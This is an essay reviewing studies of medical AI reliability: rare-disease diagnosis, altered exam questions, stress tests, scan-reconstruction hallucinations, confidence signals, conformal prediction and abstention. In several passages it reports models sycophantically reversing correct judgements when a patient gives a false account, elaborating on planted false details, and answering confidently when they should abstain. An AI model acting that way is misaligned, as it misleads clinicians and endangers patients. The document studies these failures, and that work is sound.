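Some systems can outperform physicians on rare or difficult cases, as the *RareLens* trial and the tests of OpenAI's o1 showed. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls DeepRare, published in *Nature* in 2026, the most prominent recent system that diagnoses rare diseases in several steps. DeepRare takes a written description, a list of standardised findings or genetic data, then ranks the most likely of 3,134 diseases and cites evidence. Ten specialists checked its references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average, although an accurate reference doesn't guarantee the right diagnosis.

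*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested RaDaR in more varied conditions. RaDaR is a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Its developers trained it on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which other language models wrote from catalogues of rare diseases and their signs. In the main tests, RaDaR listed five possible diseases, and the researchers counted an answer as right if the list included the patient's disease.

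RaDaR was right on 42.5% of published cases that stopped before any decisive test, such as genetic sequencing, and on 70.3% when those test results were included. Its accuracy on private records from four hospitals ranged from 48.1% to 84.1%. These records are better evidence than published cases because RaDaR could not have memorised them from the internet. But the researchers removed only the text from the first explicit mention of the diagnosis onward, so earlier notes could still include tests that a specialist had ordered because they strongly suspected the disease.

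The form of the input mattered as much as the choice of system. At three of the hospitals, Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR on a list of standardised findings instead of the full notes.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, findings only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing Hospital | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

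Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 percentage points when RaDaR had the full notes. When RaDaR had only a standard list of findings, DeepRare did better at two of the three hospitals. RaDaR's developers also ran the comparison, so it is weak evidence about which system is better. The results better support the conclusion that doctors' notes contain useful details that standard lists omit. Those missing details may partly explain why the small models that Jiang and colleagues tested on such lists did so badly with ultra-rare diseases.

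#### More examples of rare diseases

RaDaR's synthetic cases test the earlier argument that rare patients suffer mainly from a shortage of training examples. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without them. The real case reports covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding synthetic cases raised that share to 32.8%, and accuracy on these diseases rose by 7.3 percentage points. This supports the argument, but the method works only when someone has catalogued a disease's signs, and almost 2,000 rare diseases still had no examples.

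Extra training can also make a system worse at diagnosing patients unlike those it was trained on. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that training a model directly on example cases improved its results on similar patients but often worsened them on other groups, including one with rare diseases. The researchers suspect the model memorised links between particular symptoms and diseases. Their system, which learned to search for similar confirmed cases before answering, did better on rare diseases than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

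#### Earlier diagnosis and misplaced confidence

Chen and colleagues also reviewed the records of 113 patients who had made several visits before anyone suspected their rare disease. RaDaR listed up to ten diseases for each visit. For 61% of patients, the right disease appeared on the list before the doctors recorded a suspicion. For 26% it appeared at the same visit, and for 13% it never appeared. The average lead was 1.9 months, but it exceeded three months for only 13 patients.

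A list of ten diseases is a much looser standard than a doctor's recorded suspicion. All 113 patients also turned out to have a rare disease, so the study can't show how many other patients would have had needless tests because of such lists.

In a randomised trial, Chen and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose five cases each. The 40 who could only search the internet were right 28.0% of the time, and the 36 who also had RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time. But physicians with RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for those without it. Multiplying these figures by the error rates shows that confident errors made up about 33% of all cases with RaDaR and about 20% without it. The researchers describe their analysis of confidence as exploratory, so another trial would need to confirm it.

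### Published puzzles and atypical patients

A rare disease can be easier to diagnose than a common one if its signs are distinctive. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000 and causes an odd combination of signs in 80% of those who have it. If one in 100,000 patients without the disease has the same combination, a patient with those signs has about an 89% chance of having the disease.

Now suppose that 1% of patients are having a heart attack, and that 2% of heart attacks cause only nausea and tiredness. If 5% of all other patients have the same complaints, a patient with only nausea and tiredness has about a 0.4% chance of having a heart attack. A system that ranks diseases by probability would put a heart attack far down this patient's list, yet it would put the rare disease first for the other patient, even though heart attacks are 100 times as common.

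Both rankings would be correct. But among 1,000 patients with only nausea and tiredness, about four would be having a heart attack, and missing one could be fatal. A good system would recommend a quick heart tracing for many patients who turn out not to need it. A test that scores only the top diagnosis gives no credit for that recommendation.

Published cases can also be easier because the person writing one already knows the diagnosis and can select the findings that matter, leaving out months of irrelevant complaints. The case, or another report of the same disease, may also have been in the model's training text. Chen and colleagues reworded their published cases to reduce this risk but acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

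A fairer test of how systems handle atypical illness would use ordinary hospital records and compare typical and atypical patients with the same disease. If a system recognised 95% of heart attacks with chest pain but only 40% of those without it, a high score on diagnostic puzzles from journals would offer little reassurance about its use in atypical patients.

### Familiar questions with a small change

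In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rely on recognising familiar answers. They replaced the right answer to each of 100 MedQA licensing exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician found that 68 of the questions still worked. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions.

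| Model | Right on original | Right on altered version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost 18, 23 and 25 right answers, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The paper's confidence intervals also match a test of 74 questions instead of 68. These errors don't change the main result that every model did worse and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least.

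Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the altered question is harder even for someone who reasons, because it requires rejecting every wrong option. In the original, a model can be unsure about the wrong options and still choose the right one because it looks better.

Scores can fall a lot without any memorisation. Suppose a question has three wrong options and a model has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each, independently of the others. It will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). If the chance for each option is 84%, that drops to 59%, about the score of one of the three models in the middle of the table. Models may also have learned, reasonably, that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer in exams.

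The test shows that these models' scores depended heavily on seeing the right answer among the options. This matters for software that asks a model to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, since the patient's disease may not be on it. Researchers could give the altered questions to doctors to learn how much of the fall comes from poor reasoning. They could also replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and leave the right one in place. If scores fell there too, the unfamiliar wording would be part of the cause. A larger test is now possible because *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) applies the same substitution, among other changes, to more than 38,000 questions.

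#### Memory and reasons

A more direct approach is to read a model's reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) did this for four small, openly available models on 108 questions from the Spanish exam for specialist training. It counted how often a model chose the right answer but rejected another option for a wrong reason. This happened in 38% of the right answers from Qwen3-8B, 19% from Qwen3-14B, 15% from MedGemma-27B and 13% from Gemma-3-27B. The models' confidence was about as high for these answers as for those with sound reasons, so it could not be used to tell them apart. A model that rejects options for wrong reasons could easily fail on a case that it has to solve by ruling options out.

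Memory also contributes to exam scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal checked which exam questions each model could reconstruct, a sign that it had seen them before. Accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest when the models saw the answer options, and 14.5 points higher when they didn't. Some of this gap may arise because the most widely circulated questions cover better-known topics. Memory doesn't seem to explain why larger models do better, since most of the questions that only the larger model of a pair answered correctly were ones it was less able to reconstruct than usual.

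### Extra detail, conflicting accounts and writing style

Real patients add irrelevant details, contradict their test results and describe symptoms in everyday words. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on invented cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change. One set added 30–50% extraneous information, such as normal findings and past operations. In another, the patient contradicted the evidence; for instance, he denied drinking although his blood tests pointed to alcoholic liver disease.

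For the added information, they scored each answer with this formula:

score = (recall × purity) / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of important facts that the model extracted, purity is the share of its extracted facts that were important, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the answer. The measure for contradictions is how often a model abandoned a judgement it had got right in the plain version. The table shows the four leading models and a Qwen model compressed to use less memory.

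| Model | Fall in score with extra information | Correct judgements reversed after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 10% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen, compressed | 60% | 5% |

GPT-5 coped best with irrelevant information but was the leading model most easily swayed by a patient's false account. The number of cases is small. GPT-5 reversed nine judgements, and its 27% reversal rate implies that it had first got 33 of the 40 cases right. Shen and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences made it too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy, but they didn't vary the training to test this.

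The extraction score is hard to interpret. By the printed formula, a perfect answer of 99 tokens would score 0.5, yet the reported scores go above 6, so the researchers must have used some scaling that the formula leaves out. If they scaled every model's score equally, the percentage drops are still correct. But a model can score low either because it misses a vital fact or because it finds every fact and writes at length. Without the extra information, the compressed model found 93% of the important facts, about as many as the others, although its score was roughly half of GPT-5's.

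The compressed model's low reversal rate shows a weakness of judging systems by consistency, since a model can give consistent answers and still handle a messy history badly. A small Qwen model reversed 27% of its correct judgements after a contradiction, while a version with additional medical training reversed 50%. This agrees with the finding that extra training can worsen performance on unfamiliar patients, though Shen and colleagues tested only one such pair of models.

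Everyday language caused much less trouble. When patients wrote "throwing up blood" instead of the medical term, each of the four leading models kept 37 of its 39 correct judgements about urgency.

#### When doctors read the same messages

A change in a model's advice isn't necessarily a mistake, because a doctor could learn something from a frightened tone. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave rewritten cases to ten physicians as well as five models. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Physicians and models decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. The right answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original case.

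On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 91.7% of the time, and the physicians did so 90.5% of the time. If each physician's vote counted towards the majority, the comparison favoured the physicians, and their 90.5% implies that the three disagreed on about 28% of decisions. When the tone became colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original cases. The models changed their advice when most physicians saw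 no reason to. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but this was almost guaranteed by how the cases were selected, so the analysis can't show how steady physicians are in general.

All five models are older than those in use in late 2026. Most also recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, examined typing errors and writing style and found a more dangerous effect. According to MIT News, the changes were more likely to alter advice for women, and a higher percentage of women were wrongly told not to seek care. Since the direction of the error differs between studies, a hospital can't correct it by making every recommendation more cautious or less so.

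### Planted false details

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) asked language models about patients' cases that contained fabricated details. The researchers counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on a false detail, for example by explaining what a made-up test result meant. The hallucination rate ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the instructions.

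Instructions designed to prevent the problem cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the models, fell from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues also changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, but this made no significant difference. The errors therefore seem to come from the probabilities the models assign to words rather than from chance in choosing among them. These models are now old, and the rates don't measure how often the false detail led to harmful advice, since a model might explain an invented test and still recommend the right treatment.

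A language model may be unable to tell an invented disease from a real but extremely rare one, because neither name may appear in its training data. A model that rejected every unfamiliar name would do well on Omar and colleagues' test but fail patients with the rarest diseases. Researchers should therefore mix invented names with real, obscure ones in such tests. The best response to either is often to say that the name is unfamiliar and look it up.

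### Images and sound outside the training range

An image classifier can fail on an ordinary patient if the scanner differs from those used in training. Suppose a network raises an alert whenever a measured brightness is above 0.6, and a new scanner makes every image 0.1 brighter. Healthy tissue that used to measure 0.55 now measures 0.65 and sets off an alert. The network still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUROC could be as good as before even if false alarms rose sharply. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would fix this problem, but a change that affected some tissues more than others would require new training or testing.

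Other software creates the image itself from the scanner's raw measurements. Neural networks can produce a clear picture from fewer measurements, which means a shorter scan or less radiation. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), by FDA staff, explains why these networks can also add structures that aren't in the patient.

A network that reconstructs a scan from incomplete measurements may erase a rare abnormality or invent a common structure, because different tissues can produce the same measurements. Suppose a scan records only the average brightness of each block of four points. A block with all four points at 10 has an average of 10, but so does a block with three points at 0 and one at 40. The first could be normal tissue and the second a speck of calcium. The network can't distinguish them from the average, so it reconstructs the pattern that was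 more common in its training images, which is usually the right one.

Granstedt and colleagues illustrate this with a CT scan of the abdomen. They reduced the detail of a full scan fourfold and used a neural network to restore it. The restored image looked convincing but included two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that weren't in the original. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows why the errors are hard to catch, since only the full scan revealed them. Older reconstruction methods tend to leave streaks or blurring that a radiologist recognises as faults.

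They therefore define a hallucination in a medical device as a plausible error, whether or not it affects care, and argue that a device could harm more patients while making fewer serious errors. For example, if an older method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch nine, one error reaches a patient. If a neural network makes four in the same number of scans and radiologists catch only one, three reach patients. Estimates of expected harm therefore have to include the chance that someone notices the error.

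Developers can reduce these errors by building the physics of the scanner into the network. Adding noise to the training images also makes the output more stable, but it reduces performance somewhat. Neither method can recover details the scanner didn't measure. Granstedt and colleagues advise against some uses, such as generating a CT scan from a PET scan. PET mainly shows how active tissues are, so it doesn't determine the anatomy that a CT scan would show.

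Speech recognition can fail for a similar reason. Some systems, including OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, were trained to predict text from sound and have produced sentences that nobody spoke, particularly during pauses. Silence gives the model almost no information, so its output depends mainly on which words usually occur together. Software can remove silent stretches before transcription and keep the recording so that a doctor can check doubtful passages. If nobody checks, an invented medicine could enter the patient's notes, and a language model later given those notes would receive a false detail much like those that Omar and colleagues planted.

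### The objection that altered cases are artificial

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested how well medical language models withstand altered or misleading inputs. They judged that 11 studies resembled something that could plausibly happen in practice, 19 did not, and three were mixed. Fifteen of those 19 relied on deliberate deception, including the study by Omar and colleagues. Chang and colleagues accept that such tests can find weaknesses, but argue that they don't show how a system will perform in routine care.

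The criticism is fair about frequency. The experiment provides only the rate at which a model repeats false details of this kind, 44%, and not how often they appear in notes or how often repeating them leads to serious harm. Assuming that rate and serious harm from one repetition in 20, 100,000 notes would produce 22 harmful errors if the false details appear in one note in 100, but about 0.2 if they appear in one in 10,000.

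However, Chang and colleagues based their classification largely on the intent behind a question, and a model receives only the text. The input is the same whether a researcher planted a false allergy or a nurse copied it from the wrong chart. Their rules count misinformation as plausible when it comes from a patient's faulty memory or a mistake at handover and the user is asking for clarification. They also class swapping a patient's gender as implausible, but the test compares the advice that a man and a woman with the same symptoms would get, and both may visit the clinic.

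The objection is stronger against "None of the other answers", since doctors don't normally give a model a list of options with the right one removed. It is weakest against changes in tone and spelling, because patients write in many styles. But a language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions in *Sense and Sensitivity*, and real patients may express fear differently.

### Evidence from real use

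To measure how much these failures matter, a hospital could compare a random sample of 10,000 notes with its laboratory, pharmacy and imaging records. This would show how often false or contradictory details occur naturally. Researchers would correct the errors in a second copy of each affected note and run the system on both copies. Clinicians who didn't know which copy had produced which advice would judge whether the false detail had made the advice dangerous.

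If 100 notes contained such errors and the advice became dangerous in five, the estimated rate would be five in 10,000 notes. If the advice never became dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about three in 10,000. A rate close to what planted details predict would justify using artificial tests as a quick substitute, while a much lower rate would support Chang and colleagues. Researchers could make a similar comparison with patients' messages by having clinicians rewrite real ones in neutral language, without changing the symptoms, and checking whether the advice changed.

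Studying rare diseases would take longer. Researchers would have to run the system on every new patient at several ordinary clinics and follow all of them for a year or more, including those it never flagged. They could then count the diagnoses it sped up, the patients it sent for needless tests and the atypical heart attacks it missed. To test image reconstruction, they could take full scans that patients already needed, discard part of the data, and ask radiologists to read the reconstructed versions before seeing the originals. This would measure how often invented or erased structures change a diagnosis, without requiring extra scans.

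## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A system that makes errors on unusual patients would be much safer if it referred those patients to a doctor. It would need a signal that separates its likely errors from its right answers. Language models offer several such signals, and most are somewhat informative. But in the tests so far, models gave many dangerous wrong answers with almost as much confidence as right ones, and they often answered questions even when a vital fact was missing.

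To be useful, a well-calibrated signal must also discriminate, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right in 85% of cases and reports 85% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which cases to check. AUROC can measure discrimination too, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

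### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. It can add a word such as "probably" or a number such as 80% to its answer. Any language model can do this, but it generates the number as it does any other text, so the number need not match how often the model is right.

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions patients might ask about their radiology reports and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 4. Each answered 2,000 questions about 200 reports, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers, and radiologists checked a sample of 1,200.

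The confidence ratings barely varied. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a 9, and Grok gave 69% a 10. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88%) were rated 8 or higher. The abstract gives 131 such errors, but the counts for the three models total 146.

Almost every answer had a rating of 8 or more, so the 88% is less alarming than it sounds. The published rates imply that about 97% of Claude's answers were rated that high, but only 16 of its 26 serious errors were. A clinic that checked only the remaining 3% of Claude's answers would have caught the other ten serious errors. The numbers are small and the model is old, but they show that a confidence score can be almost unrelated to overall quality and still help find some of the worst errors.

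In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025), Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues introduced MetaMedQA, a test made up of medical exam questions. Some of the questions have no correct option, and some can't be answered from the information given. The researchers found that models had difficulty adjusting their confidence and often failed to identify the unanswerable questions. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a preprint from May 2026, reports results for two OpenAI models on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

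| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUROC for separating right from wrong answers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Questions with no right option that the model recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A program that gave the same answers as GPT-5.5 but always reported 84.9% confidence would score 0.128, and GPT-5.5's individual confidence ratings scored only slightly better. GPT-4.1 nano scored worse than a program that gave the same answers as it did but always reported 56.4% confidence, which would score 0.246.

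GPT-5.5 is much closer to the leading models of late 2026 than most models tested in medical studies, and its AUROC of 0.82 suggests that stated confidence has become more useful. But GPT-4.1 nano is a very small model, so the difference between the two may reflect size as well as age. GPT-5.5 also reported high average confidence in its wrong answers and failed to identify more than 40% of the unanswerable questions.

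### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a score *z* for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

For a multiple-choice question, a program can read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly. If the letters have scores of 3, 2, 0 and 0, and other tokens have negligible probabilities, the letters' probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 3% and 3%.

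This method is harder to use in a clinic. In free text, the probabilities reflect the choice of words as well as the diagnosis. A model might appear unsure because it splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. If a model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer, those paragraphs may push the probability of the final letter close to 100%, even if they expressed doubts.

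OpenAI doesn't release these probabilities for its reasoning models, so *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left those models out of part of its study. Post-training also made GPT-4's probabilities less accurate, so a hospital would need to check a finished product's probabilities against its own cases.

### Agreement across repeated answers

Developers can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and measure how often the answers agree. With free text, a program must first group answers that have the same meaning. For a question with *K* options, a common score is

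confidence = 1 − *H* / ln *K*, where *H* = −Σ *f*ᵢ ln *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of answers that choose option *i*. If a model answers a four-option question 20 times and always picks the same option, the score is 100%. If it picks one option 19 times and another once, the score is 86%. An even split between two options gives 50%.

Wind and colleagues used this kind of score for the 34 models they tested on RadSaFE-200. They describe it as a measure of stability, not a probability of being right.

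| Condition | Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in high-risk errors | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 94.9% | 87.8% | 7.1 |
| Clean evidence | 98.5% | 85.4% | 13.1 |
| Conflict evidence | 98.3% | 88.3% | 10.0 |
| Agentic retrieval | 96.8% | 93.0% | 3.8 |
| Long context | 91.6% | 81.4% | 10.2 |

Without outside evidence, the average score for high-risk errors was about what a model gets when 19 of its 20 answers agree. The gap was smallest with agentic retrieval, perhaps because a misleading search report led models to repeatedly choose the same wrong option.

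How well confidence works as a filter depends on how much the scores for correct answers and high-risk errors overlap, which the gap between their averages doesn't show. Wind and colleagues suggest that confidence could plausibly serve as a filter only if that gap exceeded 30 points. But if every correct answer scored 95% and every high-risk error 88%, a cut-off of 90% would separate them perfectly. In the closed-book condition, a hospital that discarded every answer with a score below 80% would have removed only about a third of the high-risk errors.

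More accurate models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers. Across all models and conditions, that confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 percentage points for each additional point of accuracy. This seems to conflict with the progress from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.5, but Wind and colleagues measured agreement instead of stated confidence and tested only openly available models. These two studies don't show whether the newest commercial models also repeat their errors as consistently.

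Using the most common of several answers instead of a single answer also helped little. In the eight models that Wind and colleagues tested this way, it raised closed-book accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and reduced high-risk errors by 0.3. Three quarters of the remaining high-risk errors had a confidence score of at least 80%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a signal such as token probabilities to build a set of possible answers that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. One of the two versions that Machcha and colleagues used works as follows:

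1. Developers set aside calibration cases, for which they know the right answers.
2. For each case, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A high score means that the model rated the right answer as unlikely.
3. They choose a cut-off that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. With 99 cases, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new patient, a program calculates 1 minus the probability of each possible answer and keeps every answer whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

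If the cut-off is 0.85, the program keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for a blood clot in the lung, 10% for heart failure and 5% for asthma, the set contains pneumonia and a blood clot. A hospital could let the system answer when the set contains only one diagnosis and refer the patient otherwise.

The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from actual results. A weak model produces larger sets. For example, Machcha and colleagues tested phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on clinical questions from AMBOSS, a medical education company. It answered 54.7% of them correctly, and its sets for a 90% target averaged 3.4 options. A doctor who has to choose one treatment may get little help from a list that long.

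The guarantee also requires new patients to come from the same population as the calibration cases. It may not hold for a new scanner, another hospital or a new disease.

#### Why the guarantee can fail a rare group

Coverage is the share of patients whose prediction set contains the right answer. A conformal guarantee applies to average coverage, so it can hold while coverage is very poor in a small group. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients have a rare disease and that a system achieves exactly 95% coverage overall. The sets for 500 patients then lack the right answer, and those 500 could include all 200 patients with the rare disease.

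| Patients | Number | Right answer in the set | Right answer missing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 9,800 | 9,400 | 400 | 95.9% |
| Rare disease | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Patients with the rare disease make up 2% of all patients but 20% of those whose set lacks the right answer. Even if the system missed the disease in all 200 patients who have it, overall coverage would still be 95% as long as coverage among everyone else was 96.9%.

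Developers can reduce this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each disease or group, but they need enough calibration cases. For 95% coverage with *n* cases, the cut-off is the score at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, when the scores are sorted in ascending order. With 18 cases, that is the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the program would have to keep the disease on every patient's list. A group therefore needs at least 19 cases. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, a hospital would have to see about 190,000 patients to expect 19 cases. Developers also can't set a separate cut-off for a hidden subgroup.

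### Fewer answers or more errors

With any of these signals, a hospital can set a minimum confidence below which the system leaves the case to a doctor. Raising the minimum usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system answers, but leaves more cases for doctors. Researchers call the share of cases answered "coverage", which is a different measure from the coverage of conformal sets.

Suppose a system would make 110 errors if it answered all 1,000 cases. In each row, the last two columns show the results if it answers only the cases in that row and the rows above it.

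| Confidence | Cases | Errors | Share of all cases answered | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 80–95% | 300 | 30 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 60–80% | 150 | 45 | 95% | 8.9% |
| Below 60% | 50 | 25 | 100% | 11.0% |

With a minimum confidence of 80%, the system answers 800 cases, gets 5% of them wrong and refers the other 200. It would have answered 130 of those 200 correctly. Raising the minimum to 95% refers another 300 cases and avoids 30 more errors.

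A company could make its product look safer by having it decline more cases, so a fair comparison requires that both systems answer the same share of cases. The average error rate can also hide a high error rate in a rare group. If 20 of the 500 patients in the top row had a rare disease and all ten errors were among them, half of that group would get a confident wrong answer, even though the error rate for the row was 2%.

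### When a vital fact is missing

Machcha and colleagues' test, MedAbstain, measures whether models abstain when they should. They had GPT-4.1 mini remove the fact most needed to answer each of about 2,000 exam-style questions from MedQA and AMBOSS. They then tested models on the complete and incomplete questions, with and without an option to abstain. Most of the models were small and openly available, and none was newer than 2025.

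The published accuracy and abstention rates show how the option to abstain affected results on complete AMBOSS questions. The figures below are for models that reasoned step by step and saw no example questions.

| Model | Error rate without the option | Share answered with the option | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 45.3% | 97.7% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.3% | 85.1% | 49.3% |
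| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 43.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.4% | 76.0% | 62.2% |

The option to abstain helped Qwen2.5-7B most, but that model abstained on more than half of the questions. Qwen3-14B had a higher error rate on the questions it still answered, either because it abstained on questions it would have got right or because the extra option changed its other answers. Removing the vital fact increased abstention only modestly, from 2.3% to 7.6% for phi-4 and from 56.4% to 65.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

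Human reviewers also judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of 49 sampled incomplete questions and could reasonably answer the other 11. The Qwen models abstained on 5 of the 38 (13%) and 2 of the 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that unnecessary abstention is rare and that the main problem is a failure to abstain. But these rates are no evidence that the models could distinguish the two kinds of question, although the sample is too small to rule it out.

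The results for the GPT models are less reliable. The paper lists an abstention rate of exactly zero for them on every AMBOSS version, including those without the option to abstain. In one setting, GPT-4o's accuracy and set sizes are identical to four decimal places for complete and incomplete questions.

When Machcha and colleagues turned on the Qwen models' optional reasoning mode, the models became slightly more accurate but abstained less often. The researchers note that this agrees with AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of mostly non-medical questions, in which Kirichenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the right answer from medical exam questions and offered "I abstain" as an option, which they presented as a safety decision, but models almost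 never chose it.

### When the missing facts don't matter

A test of only unanswerable questions would give full marks to a program that always abstained. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including cases in which a doctor can reach a decision despite missing information.

They used clinical scores, which add up points for a patient's risk factors. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If a patient has had a stroke, the risk is high whether or not they have diabetes. If an 80-year-old has none of the other risk factors but the record doesn't mention diabetes, the total could be 1 or 2,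 so nobody can tell whether the risk is high without asking about diabetes.

In general, if *S*min and *S*max are the lowest and highest totals that the missing facts allow and *T* is the threshold, there are three possibilities:

- If *S*min ≥ *T*, the patient meets the criterion.
- If *S*max < *T*, the patient doesn't meet it.
- If *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max, the available facts can't settle the question.

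Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases for 16 such scores and gave the cases to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each model only on scores whose rules it had explained correctly. With complete information, the models were almost always right. The next table shows their average accuracy when information was missing, weighting each model equally.

| Instruction | Right when the facts settled the question | Right when they didn't |
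|---|---|---|
| Give only the final judgement | 88% | 45% |
| Reason step by step | 90% | 56% |
| Reason step by step, with a warning about errors | 86% | 65% |

GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of the undecidable cases when it gave just a final judgement, but 57% when it reasoned step by step. Some prompts also warned that mistakes could have extreme consequences, including prison for the person asking, and told the model to abstain if unsure. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, adding this warning raised average accuracy by 9 percentage points on undecidable cases but lowered it by 4 points on decidable ones.

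In Watanabe and colleagues' study, switching from the shortest instruction to the one with the warning improved all eight models' performance on undecidable cases, and six of them did no worse on decidable ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 43% to 67% on undecidable cases and stayed at 100% on decidable ones. These results are more encouraging than their claim that reducing premature judgements "inevitably" increases unnecessary abstention, but each model was tested on at most about 30 cases of each kind, so small losses could have gone unnoticed.

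The models' most common mistake was filling in missing facts with plausible values, such as treating a patient as not having diabetes because the record didn't mention it. This accounted for 102 of 125 errors in step-by-step answers. Asking the models to check their own judgements didn't help, since accuracy on undecidable cases was no higher among the answers they marked as correct.

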